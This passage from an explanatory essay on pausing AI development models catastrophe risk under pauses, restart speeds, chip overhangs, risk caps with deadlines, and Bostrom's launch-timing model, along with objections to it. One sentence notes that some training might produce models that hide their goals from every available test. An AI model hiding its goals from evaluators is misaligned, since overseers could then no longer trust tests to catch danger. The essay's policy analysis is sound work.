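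Trammell and Aschenbrenner give a simple example of this kind of danger. Suppose that hazard is proportional to the level of technology, A, and that protective tools and policies reduce it over time at a rate that does not depend on technological progress, so that the hazard in year t is A/(1 + t)². If A grows as the square root of 1 + t, cumulative hazard never exceeds 2. If A grows as (1 + t)^1.5, cumulative hazard has no limit and catastrophe is eventually certain. Hazard does not depend directly on the speed of progress in this example, but faster progress still leads to catastrophe because it raises A without bringing protection any sooner.

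The next table applies both effects to the reference scenario. It shows the probability of catastrophe after pauses that begin at the start of the takeoff period. It covers unrestricted restarts with three values of p and a restart at the old pace. Safety research still gets its usual 5 percent of compute. Without a pause, the probability is 75 percent in every case.

| How development resumes | 1-year pause, no learning | 3-year pause, no learning | 1-year pause, fitted productivity | 3-year pause, fitted productivity |
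|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted, p = 1 | 70 percent | 62 percent | 52 percent | 14 percent |
| Unrestricted, p = 1.5 | 74 percent | 80 percent | 55 percent | 21 percent |
| Unrestricted, p = 2 | 78 percent | 95 percent | 59 percent | 34 percent |
| Old pace, any p | 76 percent | 77 percent | 40 percent | 8 percent |

If researchers learn nothing, a one-year pause with an unrestricted restart raises the risk when p is above about 1.64. For a three-year pause, this threshold falls to about 1.35. A long pause raises the top speed far more than a short one does, so its result depends more on how dangerous speed is.

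At the fitted productivity, every pause in the table lowers the risk, even with p = 2, but the overhang makes a pause much less effective. A one-year pause leaves a 40 percent probability of catastrophe if development resumes at its old pace, and 52 percent or more if it resumes faster. In Gan's own results, the gap is smaller for pauses that move capability compute to safety research. Such a pause leaves 15 percent with a restart at the old pace, and a similar pause that begins in month 1.5 leaves 20 percent with an unrestricted restart.

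Which restart is safer therefore depends on how productive safety research is. If p = 1 and researchers learn little, the faster restart is safer because it spends less time at the dangerous levels. At the same p, a restart at the old pace becomes safer once safety research is about 30 percent as productive as the fitted value. With a higher p, that threshold is lower.

### How hazard might respond to speed

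The most direct reason to expect a p above 1 is that faster development gives testers less time with each model. In a hypothetical example, if each month of testing finds half of a model's remaining dangerous flaws, testers with three months per model miss one flaw in eight. If development goes twice as fast, they have six weeks and miss 35 percent. Each step is then 2.8 times as dangerous, which corresponds to p = 2.5.

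In the same example, p would be lower if testing were already very rushed, because there would be less testing left to lose by going faster. If testers started with only two weeks per model, they would miss 71 percent of the flaws. Halving their time would raise this to 84 percent, for a p of 1.25.

Accumulated hardware might also let a developer skip intermediate models, which would give researchers fewer chances to notice a problem while it was still mild. If the danger of a step grows with the square of its size, one jump across four generations would be four times as dangerous as four single-generation steps combined. The extra danger in this example comes only from the size of the steps, so a developer could avoid it by training every intermediate model, even while moving fast. But training each model takes time, so a developer in a hurry has a reason to skip some.

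Laws and institutions may adjust more slowly than either developers or testers. In *Technology Speed Limits* (2026), the economists Koh and Sanguanmoo note that expanding a technology more slowly leaves time to write rules and develop technical remedies such as safety research or vaccines. In one version of their model, a harmful technology may become safe over time, but this is less likely the more widely people already use it. Under that assumption, a rapid restart would leave less time to find remedies and also make them harder to find.

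A related concern is that a developer with more chips can run more AI systems as researchers. *An illustrative model of backfire risks from pausing AI research*, a forum post, assumes that an explosive takeoff begins at a fixed level of capability, which developers can reach through larger budgets, better hardware or better software. If a pause holds back software, they reach that level later, with more hardware and many software improvements still undiscovered. They can then run many copies of their new model to find those improvements.

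The post compares two rates of growth in training budgets. When developers use up their room for larger budgets three times as fast before takeoff, the top speed rises from 24 to 52 orders of magnitude of effective compute a year. Without the additional AI researchers, it rises only from 25.5 to 28. According to the post, a pause on software would have a similar effect, though it describes these numbers as much more illustrative than predictive. The post calculates only the speed of takeoff, so we would still need a value for p to estimate the probability of catastrophe.

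There are also good arguments for a p close to 1. Some models would be dangerous however long their developers took to build them. If a training method reliably produces models that hide their goals from every available test, more weeks of the same tests will not help. The forum post also raises the possibility that takeoff would be far too fast anyway. If it had to be a million times slower to improve our chances, a restart at twice the speed would make little difference.

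Testing can also become faster. After a one-year pause, testers who keep their share of compute have four times as many chips. If their work speeds up as much as capability research does, they can do the same tests in half the time, matching the developer's doubled speed at the restart. Benchmarks that software can run and score would probably get this speedup, but studies of how people use a model over several months and reviews by a fixed number of experts would not.

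So p probably varies. It should be highest where a faster pace removes checks that would have worked, and close to 1 where checks would have failed anyway or can keep up. A p of 1.5 or 2 is therefore plausible for part of the takeoff period, but the evidence does not support a particular value.

### Measuring the effect of speed

A useful first step would be to count serious incidents per unit of capability gained. Suppose two developers advance by the same amount on a common capability scale, such as the one Ho and colleagues built from benchmarks. One takes six months and the other takes three. If the faster developer's new models cause 40 percent more incidents, then 2^(p−1) = 1.4, and p is about 1.5.

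The comparison would have to use models of similar capability. AI companies have tended to release models faster as they became more capable, so a simple count of incidents over time would mix the danger of speed with the danger of capability. The count should also leave out incidents caused by people using older models, because those belong to state hazard. A fast developer may also differ in other ways, such as being less careful at any speed.

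Experiments on testing would avoid some of these problems. An evaluator could give several teams the same model and record when each team finds each dangerous behavior. If the teams make nearly all their discoveries within two weeks, a shorter testing period would miss few dangerous behaviors. If they are still finding serious problems after three months, faster releases would leave many such problems undetected. Repeating the experiment with more compute and with AI agents as testers would show whether testing can keep up with a faster restart.

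Developers could also test how much they learn from intermediate models. They could ask safety researchers to predict how a new model will fail, giving some of them access to the model just before it and others only to a much older one. If the researchers with the older model predict nearly as well, skipping generations is less dangerous than it seems.

These measurements would show which checks suffer when development speeds up, which would help a regulator decide how tightly to control the restart. They would not measure catastrophe directly, and common failures might rise in proportion to speed while the rare failure that matters most rises much faster.

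### Resuming at the old pace

A government can keep the time it gained by holding developers to the repeated-path benchmark, which gives capability research the same amount of compute at each stage as it would have had without the pause. With compute doubling every six months, the share for capability research after a pause of τ months is

50 percent/2^(τ/6).

The share is 25 percent after a six-month pause, 12.5 percent after a year, and 0.8 percent after three years. It stays constant after the restart because total compute keeps growing just as it would have along the original path. Every later model then arrives late by exactly the length of the pause.

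If a developer resumes after a one-year pause and gives safety research the usual 5 percent of its compute, it has 82.5 percent left for customers, compared with 45 percent before. It could instead keep the customers' share at 45 percent and raise the share for safety research to 42.5 percent. At the fitted productivity, researchers would then learn almost twice as fast as usual throughout the takeoff period. If safety effort had stayed at its usual level during the pause, this larger share would lower the probability of catastrophe from 40 to about 15 percent.

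The limit works only if hardware alone improved during the pause. Suppose algorithms also became 2.4 times as efficient, as in the earlier example where they improve at half their normal rate. Capability research could then use only about 5 percent of compute without exceeding the old pace, so a regulator who allowed 12.5 percent would get faster progress than intended. It would be safer to also track the capability of new models and lower the share if capability advances ahead of schedule.

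The limit also leaves the overhang in place. While it applies, the developer owns four times as much hardware as it needs for capability research at its old share. If a court struck down the limit halfway through the takeoff period, the developer could return to a 50 percent share and double its research speed as soon as it moved the work to the additional chips.

### Lifting limits in stages

If a government returns to normal gradually on fixed dates, capability research can move fastest at the worst time. Suppose that after a one-year pause, capability research gets 12.5 percent of compute for six months, 25 percent for the next six, and 50 percent after that. In Gan's model, the developer has covered about 41 percent of the capability range when the last limit ends. It then covers the remaining 59 percent in 2.4 months, compared with four months at full speed.

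At the end of the takeoff period, this developer moves 62 percent faster than it would have without a pause, compared with 35 percent faster if there were no limits after the restart. The staged plan gives researchers about three more months in total, but compute keeps growing during those months, and the developer gets full use of it just before building the most dangerous models.

Basing the stages on evidence rather than dates would avoid this. A regulator could raise the share only after testers had examined the latest model and found that its safeguards worked, and could lower it again if they found a serious problem. The old pace would remain the default, and developers would have a reason to make their models easier to test.

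*Technology Speed Limits* supports this approach more generally. Koh and Sanguanmoo find that when a regulator does not know how learning about a technology will go, the best guarantee comes from an adaptive speed limit, which changes as people learn. It is the only policy with this guarantee that the regulator would still want to follow later. A fixed timetable lacks this property because new evidence can make the next date look reckless or needlessly late. But their result assumes that the regulator can enforce the limit, and in an accelerating takeoff, tests would have to be quick enough to guide changes to the limit.

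### Limiting the stock of chips

The remaining option is to prevent the overhang. If compute does not grow during the pause, the developer follows its old path with its old 50 percent share, and nobody has to enforce a special limit. If compute doubles during the year instead of quadrupling, research restarts about 1.4 times as fast as before the pause, and keeping to the old pace requires cutting the share to 25 percent.

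A limit on hardware would be harder to reverse than a cap on capability research. A developer can quickly move existing chips to new work, but it has to wait for new chips to be made and new data centers to be built. A government that fears a sudden repeal therefore has a reason to limit hardware. It would have to act early because much of the coming year's hardware is already on order. Rivals abroad could also buy the chips unless they accepted a similar limit.

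Limiting chips also deprives safety research and customers of the additional compute. After a one-year pause with normal growth, a developer has four times its original compute and can follow its old path with 87.5 percent left for other uses. If its stock stays constant, it has 50 percent left, which is one seventh as much compute. In Gan's model, safety research depends on its share of compute and not on the amount, so the smaller remaining share would slow learning. If the amount also matters, the loss is larger. Limiting chips is therefore most attractive when a government doubts that it can control how developers use them, and least attractive when it can direct the spare capacity to safety research.

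## Choosing when to start under a risk limit and a deadline

A government that can hold developers to their earlier pace after a pause still has to choose when the pause should start. Starting early reduces risk over more of AI development, but starting later lets researchers study stronger models. They may learn more each month from those models, and their findings don't have to generalize as far to apply to the most dangerous ones.

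### When waiting lowers the risk

Gan compares two pauses of the same length, one starting in month t₁ and the other in the later month t₂. Safety research gets the same share of compute in both, and afterward development repeats the rest of the original path at the old pace. Waiting until t₂ lowers the cumulative hazard only if the extra protection after t₂ outweighs two losses. The hazard between t₁ and t₂ gets no protection from the pause, and the developer stands still with a more dangerous model. In symbols, the later start is better if and only if

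∫ from t₂ to T of λ(u)[e^(−z₁(u)) − e^(−z₂(u))] du > ∫ from t₁ to t₂ of λ(u)[1 − e^(−z₁(u))] du + E₂ − E₁.

Here λ(u) is the hazard in month u without a pause, and T is the end of the takeoff period. E₁ and E₂ are the hazards that accumulate during the earlier and later pause. The amounts of knowledge from each pause that still help in month u are z₁(u) and z₂(u). For a pause of δ months that starts in month t,

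z(u) = m(t) × δ × e^(−d[F(u) − F(t)]),

where m(t) is the knowledge gained per month of pause, F is capability on a scale from 0 to 1, and d is the rate at which knowledge loses value as capability advances.

For example, suppose that safety research becomes three times as productive over the takeoff period and no knowledge is lost. A 12-month pause moves the compute for capability research to safety research. A pause that begins at the start yields 2.23 units of safety knowledge and removes 89 percent of all later hazard. One that begins in month 12 yields 3.08 units and removes 95 percent. About 1.17 of the cumulative hazard lies after month 12, so the later pause removes an extra 0.07 from that period. But waiting also leaves 0.19 more hazard in the first 12 months and adds 0.07 during the pause itself. The probability of catastrophe is 15 percent with the early pause and 30 percent with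 the later one.

### Four cases for a 12-month pause

Gan finds the best month to start a pause under four combinations of assumptions. In all four, the pause lasts 12 months and moves capability compute to safety, and developing AI at full speed carries a 75 percent probability of catastrophe.

| Safety productivity by the end of takeoff | Knowledge that survives the takeoff period | Best start | Fall in probability if the pause starts at once | Fall with the best start |
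|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | All | Month 0 | 60.2 points | 60.2 points |
| Tripled | All | Month 0 | 59.8 points | 59.8 points |
| Unchanged | Half | Month 2.1 | 44.4 points | 44.4 points |
| Tripled | Half | Month 9.2 | 44.8 points | 47.9 points |

Waiting makes a noticeable difference only in the last case. By month 9.2, capability has covered just 18 percent of its range, but research is 22 percent more productive and each finding keeps 14 percent more of its value to the end. Together, these increase useful knowledge by 39 percent at every later level. The pause then cuts the final model's hazard by a factor of 4.7 instead of 3, and the probability of catastrophe is 27 percent instead of 30. If productivity doesn't change, waiting until month 2.1 lowers that probability by only 0.03 percentage points.

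In the second row, tripled productivity gives little reason to wait because a 12-month pause at the start already removes most of the later hazard, leaving little for better research to improve. The reason to wait is stronger for shorter pauses. Applying Gan's formula to a one-month pause, we find that the best start is in about month 11, when the pause lowers the probability by 7.0 points instead of 6.5.

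A slower takeoff strengthens the case for waiting. If the takeoff lasts 36 months, the best start in the last case is month 26.1, and the probability falls by 50.0 points instead of 43.8. With half retention alone, the best start is month 21.3, but waiting until then still gains only about one point.

Month 0 is also the earliest date the model allows, so the first two rows don't show whether an even earlier pause would be better. It may not be, because the first AI model of the takeoff period poses so little state hazard that pausing with a weaker one would avoid hardly any exposure. Researchers would probably also learn less from a weaker one, as Amodei argues about the models of 2023.

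### Splitting the pause

A government could also pause more than once. Carlsmith would apply safety standards again at each new level of capability, and thinks it is misleading to picture restraint as a single pause after which the race resumes unchanged.

To test a simple version of this idea, we use the assumptions in the last row of the table. Suppose a developer pauses for six months at the start, follows the original path through month 12, and then pauses for another six months. The probability of catastrophe falls by about 50 points, compared with 47.9 for the best single pause. The first pause reduces the risk early in the path and makes the second pause less dangerous. The second pause provides newer knowledge for the models that pose most of the danger.

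Splitting helps only because knowledge fades and research improves. If neither happens, taking all 12 months at the start is still best.

### Whether a later pause would happen

The comparison so far assumes that a government that plans to pause in month 9 will actually do so. Dickens (2026), in *Pausing AI at human level seems harder than pausing ASAP*, gives several reasons to doubt this. AI that can do most jobs as well as skilled people will be extremely valuable, so companies will lobby harder against a pause. If such AI can speed up safety research, it can also speed up capability research, perhaps enough for small groups to do it in secret. Dickens also doubts that a leading developer would stop at the last minute as planned, because it would have to accept a certain loss to avoid an uncertain danger.

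The AI Futures Project adds that a government might change its mind, or that people might agree they have reached a milestone only after passing more dangerous ones. An earlier start would also set a precedent and give regulators practice. As a reason to start later, Dickens points out that the public already dislikes AI and would dislike it more if it took people's jobs, which could make a pause easier to win.

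Even a small chance that the later pause won't happen can cancel the benefit of waiting. In the last row of the table, starting at once lowers the probability by 44.8 points and waiting lowers it by 47.9. A government that is certain it can pause now should therefore wait only if the later pause is at least 94 percent likely to happen (44.8/47.9). With a 36-month takeoff period, the threshold is 88 percent.

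The split pause is less fragile because its first six months still lower the probability by about 25 points if the second half never happens. Splitting is therefore better than taking all 12 months at once if the second half has at least an 80 percent chance of happening.

The AI Futures Project is confident that aggressive limits would be good from about the start of the takeoff period, but in August 2026 its members disagreed about whether to start immediately. Lifland and Amodei both favor acting now and disagree mainly about how much to restrict. Lifland wants a pause, while Amodei wants only a slowdown at "this most treacherous stretch of the journey".

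### A cap on hazard and a limit on delay

So far, we have looked for the start date with the lowest total risk. A government may also want to promise limits on the risk in each month and on the length of the delay. The AI Futures Project suggests that regulators could cap the existential risk from each company at, for example, 1 percent a month. Since the group expects China to catch up about a year after a US halt, a government might also promise not to delay development by more than 12 months.

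Gan defines the risk limit and the deadline exactly. Total hazard may never exceed 0.0492 a month, or about 1.6 percent for each of three companies, and no level of capability may arrive more than 12 months late. The limit on delay applies to every level because a rival could overtake the leader at any point. At full speed, total hazard exceeds its limit from month 13.1 onward.

The two promises conflict because a cap requires a minimum amount of safety knowledge. Without any such knowledge, the final model's state hazard would be 2.82 a month, about 57 times the cap. Safety knowledge S multiplies hazard by e^(−S), so by the time the final model arrives, researchers need

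S ≥ ln(2.82/0.0492) = 4.05.

The hazard must halve 5.8 times. At the fitted productivity, each halving takes 2.9 months with all compute in safety research, so researchers need at least 17.2 months. They have at most 30 months, made up of 18 months of full-speed development and 12 months of permitted delay.

If research is less productive than the fitted value, the 17.2 months grow in proportion. At half the fitted value, they become 34.4 months, which is more than the 30 available. If productivity might be below 17.2/30, or 0.57, of the fitted value, no rule can guarantee meeting both the risk limit and the deadline, whether it pauses development, slows it, or changes the order of the research.

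The same calculation gives the minimum productivity for other caps and limits on delay. It assumes that all compute goes to safety research for the entire time, which would leave none for development, so the real requirements are higher.

| Permitted delay | Cap of 0.0246 a month | Cap of 0.0492 a month | Cap of 0.0984 a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 0.84 | 0.72 | 0.59 |
| 12 months | 0.67 | 0.57 | 0.47 |
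| 24 months | 0.48 | 0.41 | 0.34 |

Halving the cap requires halving the hazard once more, however strict the cap already is. At the fitted productivity, that takes 2.9 months of research. A government with 12 months to spare can therefore meet a much stricter cap if research is productive.

These figures depend on the 75 percent estimate of the risk at full speed. If the true risk is 25 percent and the cap stays at 0.0492 a month, the minimum productivity falls from 0.57 to 0.35. If the true risk is 5 percent, full-speed development at the fitted productivity stays under the cap without a pause. Gan instead lowers the cap along with the risk, to 0.0102 a month for a 25 percent risk, and the minimum stays at 0.57.

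Development can meet the cap and still be unsafe. A constant hazard of 0.0492 a month over 30 months would give a 77 percent probability of catastrophe. The cap substantially lowers the total risk only if the hazard stays well below it for most of that time.

### Learning first, then repeating the full-speed path

Gan constructs a policy that keeps both promises, which shows that they are sometimes achievable. The developer devotes all compute to safety research for the first 12 months, then repeats the full-speed path exactly one year late. During the repeat, capability research needs only 12.5 percent of compute, and the rest still goes to safety research. Customers get nothing until the takeoff period ends in month 30.

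The final model is the hardest to keep under the cap. The developer is still advancing at full pace when it arrives, so step hazard equals state hazard and the total is twice the state hazard. Researchers therefore need to halve the hazard one more time than in the earlier calculation, which raises the required knowledge from 4.05 to 4.74.

If research is 0.69 times as productive as the fitted value, the first year produces 1.96 units of this knowledge and the next 18 months produce 2.78, which is just enough. The policy meets both the risk limit and the deadline at this productivity or higher. The probability of catastrophe under the policy is 8 percent at 0.69 and 2 percent at the fitted value. Full-speed development would carry a risk of about 88 percent at 0.69, because less productive research also provides less protection during development.

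The result depends on using the spare compute for safety after the restart. If safety research returns to its usual 5 percent share and the rest goes to customers, the policy meets the cap only when productivity is at least 1.08 times the fitted value. At the fitted value, this version exceeds the cap near the end, although its total risk is only 9 percent.

Both policies also require the first model to be fairly safe, because researchers start with no safety knowledge. If that model's state hazard already exceeded the cap, the developer would break its promise on the first day.

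### What remains open

Below 0.57, no rule can meet both the risk limit and the deadline, and from 0.69 upward, learning first meets both. Gan leaves open whether any rule can do so between those values. Most of the gap comes from step hazard, which the 0.57 figure doesn't include. The extra halving adds 17 percent to the knowledge required, while the compute used in development adds only about 3 percent to the gap.

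Slowing down at the end would probably close part of the gap, because step hazard is proportional to speed. It would add little time, because the developer crosses the last levels quickly. In one plan, the developer learns for 11 months, repeats the path at full pace until half a month of work is left, and then takes a full month to cover what remains. Using the scenario's inputs, we estimate that this plan would meet both the risk limit and the 30-month deadline at a productivity of about 0.63.

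The gap between the productivity that learning first requires and the minimum for any rule becomes much wider if early knowledge loses its value. If half of that knowledge survives the takeoff period, learning first requires a productivity of 1.07, so it fails even at the fitted value, while the minimum for any rule is 0.49. The calculation of the minimum ignores the loss, whereas learning first does much of its research with the weakest model, whose lessons lose the most value by the end of takeoff. Rising productivity also widens the gap. If productivity triples by the end, learning first requires 0.64, but the minimum for any rule is only 0.22, because that calculation lets researchers work at the final, highest productivity from the beginning.

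In both cases, the lower figure is too generous, so the gap does not measure how much better another policy could do. A longer takeoff period makes the promises easier to keep. At 36 months, with a slightly stricter cap of 0.0358, the two bounds are 0.50 and 0.59.

For a regulator, a reliable lower bound on safety productivity may therefore be more useful than a best guess. Evidence that rules out productivity below 0.69 supports a guarantee, provided that early knowledge keeps its value, but evidence that productivity is probably near the fitted value does not if it could also be half that value.

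### Checking a proposed date

Suppose someone proposes a single pause of δ months starting in month t, followed by the original path at the old pace. Gan gives a check for whether it would keep both promises:

- **Before the pause:** hazard must not have exceeded the cap at any time up to month t.
- **During the pause:** the state hazard of the current model must be at or below the cap when the pause begins. It then falls as researchers learn.
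- **After the pause:** the new knowledge must keep every later model under the cap, and the pause must not exceed the permitted delay.

For the last part, let c be the cap and R the fraction of the new knowledge that still helps in a later month u. The pause must last at least

ln(λ(u)/c)/(m(t) × R)

months for every later month u in which hazard would otherwise exceed the cap.

A 12-month pause that starts in month 14 of the reference scenario and moves capability compute to safety fails the first part, because hazard has already reached 0.067 a month. The same pause starting in month 12 passes the first two parts, with hazard at 0.035 a month before the pause and 0.018 when it begins. But the final model's hazard would be 1.20 a month without the pause, and reducing that to 0.0492 takes 17.2 months of research at this rate, about five months longer than the pause lasts.

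Starting the pause earlier does not help meet the cap, because in the reference scenario productivity is constant and no knowledge is lost. Even a pause at month 0, which cuts the total risk to 15 percent, leaves the final hazard at 0.13 a month, 2.6 times the cap. Meeting the cap within 12 months also requires giving safety research the spare compute after the restart.

The next table shows the results of the check when productivity triples and half of the knowledge survives. No starting date passes at the scenario's cap, so Gan also tries looser caps.

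| Cap per month | Shortest pause that works from month 0 | Starting months that work for a 12-month pause | Best of these | Fall in probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0492 | 35.5 months | None | None | None |
| 0.15 | 23.5 months | 13.5 to 15.8 | 13.5 | 43.2 points |
| 0.30 | 16.0 months | 8.5 to 16.7 | 9.2 | 47.9 points |
| 0.50 | 10.5 months | 0 to 17.2 | 9.2 | 47.9 points |

A risk cap can force a pause to start later as well as earlier. Under a cap of 0.15 a month, a pause that starts before month 13.5 yields too little lasting knowledge to protect the final models, and one that starts after month 15.8 is too late to keep risk under the cap. Starting at month 13.5, the earliest date that satisfies the cap, lowers the total risk by 43.2 points. Starting immediately would lower it by 44.8 points but break the cap, so a regulator who cares most about total risk should not treat this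 cap as absolute.

To run the check, the regulator would need hazard estimates from outside assessors, and it should assume the lowest safety productivity it cannot rule out. Lifland thinks contested judgments are unavoidable given the current state of risk assessment. The AI Futures Project now prefers caps on research compute, partly in place of the risk-based rules it described in August.

If the true hazard could be twice the estimate, a regulator with a cap of 0.30 should choose a starting date that would also meet a cap of 0.15. That reduces the range of possible dates from about eight months to just over two.

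## Weighing lower risk against delayed benefits

In the reference scenario, a longer pause at the start of the takeoff period always lowers the risk, provided that development resumes at its old pace. A government that cared only about this risk would never let development resume. But during a pause, people die of diseases that better AI might have cured, other dangers to humanity persist, and customers go without better services. How long a pause should last depends on how much weight we give to these losses.

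### When to stop waiting

Damon Binder's 2021 model, which Bostrom calls minimalist, gives a simple rule. Binder considers superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, and assumes that if it works as intended it will protect humanity from other threats, such as nuclear war and engineered pandemics. Until then, those threats carry a background extinction hazard of μ a year. Launching superintelligence in year t causes a catastrophe with probability p(t), which falls as safety research advances. The chance that humanity survives both dangers is

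V(t) = e^(−μt) × [1 − p(t)].

Waiting lowers the first factor and raises the second. Setting the derivative to zero gives

−p′(t)/[1 − p(t)] = μ.

The left side is the proportional rate at which the chance of a safe launch improves. Humanity should wait while this rate exceeds the background hazard and launch once the two are equal. If p falls at a constant proportional rate r, the best time to launch is when p reaches μ/(μ + r).

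For example, suppose the launch risk starts at 20 percent and falls by 10 percent a year, so r is 0.105, and the background hazard is 0.1 percent a year. Humanity should launch when the risk reaches 0.94 percent, which takes 29 years. With a background hazard of 1 percent a year, it should launch at 8.7 percent, after about 8 years. Binder points out that a government worried about its own survival may face a higher hazard than humanity and therefore accept a riskier launch. Sharing safety techniques with such a government could even increase the danger to humanity by tempting it to launch too early.

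The same rule applies to Gan's model, where the chance of avoiding catastrophe is e^(−H) and H is the cumulative hazard. The proportional rate at which this chance improves equals the monthly reduction in H from waiting. After δ months of pause at the start of the takeoff period, that rate is 0.117 × e^(−0.0861δ). With a background hazard of 0.1 percent a year, waiting is worthwhile for 84 months, or seven years. By then the probability of catastrophe is 2.8 percent, close to the 2.7 percent after an endless pause. This optimistically assumes that researchers keep learning from the same model at the same rate for all seven years.

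### Counting only people alive today

Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* replaces the extinction hazard with ordinary mortality. It considers only the interests of people now alive, about 170,000 of whom die every day. The average person has about 40 years left, so the model uses a constant mortality rate of 1/40, or 2.5 percent, a year. In the model, medicine after a successful launch keeps everyone's mortality at the level of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years.

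If the only choices are to launch now or never, launching increases life expectancy when (1 − p) × 1,400 exceeds 40, which means when p is below 97 percent. If superintelligence would add only 20 years to people's lives, the threshold falls to 33 percent.

When people can also wait for safety research, the best time to launch is when the risk has fallen to

p = (m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + r),

where m₀ and m₁ are annual mortality before and after a successful launch. Because m₁ is tiny, this is almost Binder's formula with mortality in place of the extinction hazard. But mortality of 2.5 percent is 25 times the hazard in the example above, so waiting costs much more. With a risk of 20 percent that falls by 10 percent a year, the best wait is 8 months instead of 29 years.

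The next table gives Bostrom's best waits for several starting risks.

| Fall in launch risk per year | Start at 5 percent | Start at 20 percent | Start at 50 percent | Start at 80 percent | Start at 95 percent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 percent | None | None | None | 14.3 years | 31.4 years |
| 10 percent | None | 8.1 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years | 15.5 years |
| 50 percent | 6.8 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years | 4.8 years |
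| 90 percent | 8.2 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years | 2.0 years |

The 31.4 years in the top row is a correction by a reader who reran the model. The paper has 14.3 years there.

The best wait is short when safety progress is either very slow or very fast. In the 50 percent column, if the risk falls by only 1 percent a year, a year of waiting raises the chance of a safe launch from 50 to 50.5 percent. That is a proportional gain of 1 percent, less than the 2.5 percent of people who die during the year, so waiting isn't worth it. If the risk falls by 90 percent a year, it drops to about 1 percent in 1.7 years, and further waiting can remove little more. The longest waits come at rates in between, when each year lowers the risk enough to justify the deaths but the work takes many years.

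The reference scenario shows the same pattern. If we use mortality of 2.5 percent a year as the background hazard in Binder's rule, the best pause at the start of the takeoff period is 3.9 years and leaves a 5 percent probability of catastrophe. The best pause lengthens to 6.4 years if the productivity of safety research is half its fitted value and to almost 15 years if it is a tenth, then shortens to 11 years if it is a twentieth. Below about 4 percent of the fitted value, no pause is worthwhile.

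The model's constant mortality rate makes these waits too short. In reality, 170,000 people die each day, or 62 million a year, which is less than 0.8 percent of the world's population. In the model, three times as many people die in the first year, because it spreads deaths that mostly occur in old age across all ages. With mortality of 0.8 percent, the best pause in the reference scenario is 5 years instead of 3.9. The 8-month wait in the table becomes roughly ten years, although mortality among people now alive would rise somewhat over that time as they aged.

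### A burst of safety progress at the end

Bostrom also considers a version in which the rate of safety progress changes. Before superintelligence exists, researchers can study only weaker systems. Once they have the actual system but have not yet deployed it, they can test it under controlled conditions and use its abilities in their own work. Progress is therefore very fast for a few months, then slows once they have solved the easier problems.

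Under one set of assumptions, the launch risk falls at 70 percent a year for the first 3.6 months after the system is ready, at 25 percent for the next year, at 5 percent for the following five years, and at 2 percent after that. The risk therefore falls by nearly half in the first 1.3 years, and by less than a quarter of what remains over the next five. The assumptions also include a 3 percent annual discount rate, life that is twice as good after a successful launch, and moderate risk aversion.

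| Starting risk | Best wait, system ready now | Best wait after completion, system ready in 5 years | Average wait with safety tests, system ready now |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 percent | 3.6 months | 3.6 months | 1.7 years |
| 20 percent | 1.3 years | 9.4 months | 2.7 years |
| 50 percent | 1.3 years | 1.3 years | 4.9 years |
| 80 percent | 6.3 years | 2.2 years | 7.3 years |
| 95 percent | 6.3 years | 5.0 years | 8.6 years |

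In many cases, the best time to launch is exactly when safety progress slows down, because another month of waiting suddenly reduces the risk by less. The risk at launch can still be very high. If it starts at 50 percent, the best time to launch is after 1.3 years, when it is still 26 percent.

A decision-maker who could also speed up development would often do so. If the system would normally be ready in ten years and the starting risk is 20 or 50 percent, the best plan is to build it at once and launch it 1.3 years later. Bostrom summarizes this as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". The plan assumes that hurrying adds no danger and that researchers can keep the finished system from doing harm while they study it. In the reference scenario, by contrast, late models remain in use during a pause, so late pauses can raise the risk.

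### Letting tests decide when to launch

In the last column of the table, the decision-maker does not know the starting risk and initially considers seven values, from 1 to 99 percent, equally likely. Researchers run a new test each time safety work has cut the risk by another fifth. The system fails each test with a probability equal to its current risk, so a system with a 20 percent chance of causing extinction still has an 80 percent chance of passing. Such tests can identify extremely dangerous systems but are little help in distinguishing a 10 percent risk from a 20 percent one.

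After each result, the decision-maker revises the estimate of the risk and decides whether to launch or keep waiting. Even when a system's risk is 5 percent, the decision-maker waits 1.7 years on average, because it takes time to find out how safe the system is.

Under the assumptions above, tests lengthen the average wait from 3.9 to 5.1 years and lower the average risk at launch from 22.9 to 20.6 percent. If the five-year stage of safety progress is twice as fast, tests shorten the wait from 6.3 to 4.2 years and raise the risk from 15.4 to 16.9 percent. Both outcomes are 3 to 4 percent better than the best fixed-length pause by Bostrom's measure of expected value. The gain comes from launching early after good results and late after bad ones, so it disappears if a government has committed to a date.

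### Objections to Bostrom's model

Most of the criticism concerns future generations. One reader compared the model's values to those of someone who would kill anyone to avoid dying. The reader argued that, under the model, earlier generations should have gambled humanity's survival on a slim hope of immortality. Bostrom replied that he would not endorse these values all things considered, but that they could be part of a more plausible view. He added that voters and governments mostly look after people who already exist. The reader answered that caring less about future people is very different from being indifferent to extinction.

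Even a small concern for future people greatly lengthens the wait. The reader who corrected the table asked how long people would wait if they gave up 10 percent of their life expectancy for the sake of future generations. With a 20 percent risk that falls by 10 percent a year, the wait rises from 8 months to 11 years, and life expectancy falls from 1,120 to 1,008 years. The wait increases so much because waiting past the best time lowers life expectancy only slightly at first, as the lower launch risk makes up for most of the additional deaths. If people gave up half their life expectancy, they would wait at least 28 years in every case in Bostrom's table.

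The same reader also criticized the 97 percent threshold. Bostrom notes that p can stand for the expected share of humanity that dies. The model therefore treats a 97 percent chance that everyone dies as equivalent to killing 97 percent of people with certainty so that the rest can live for 1,400 years. Most people would find the certain killing monstrous, and the gamble is arguably worse because it will probably leave nobody to rebuild.

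Bostrom replied that a risk below the threshold means a launch would raise life expectancy, not that the risk is acceptable. The simple model ignores fairness and the possibility that people value each additional year of life less than the last. Deliberately killing people may also be morally different from allowing a technology to proceed, even if the same number die. When the later models include discounting, risk aversion and a better life after launch, launching at 80 percent risk is not worthwhile, even if safety never improves. Launching at 50 percent risk still is, so the objection applies to these models too.

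The result also depends on the assumed gain in lifespan. If superintelligence raised life expectancy from 40 to only 60 years, the 8-month wait would become almost 11 years under the same formula. Medicine might also lengthen lives without superintelligence. One reader complained that the paper gives no probability for this and treats it only as a variation. In that variation, mortality falls to the level of healthy 20-year-olds as soon as the system is ready. With a starting risk of 80 percent, the best wait rises from 6.3 to 18 years, or to 34 years if the discount rate is 1.5 percent instead of 3.

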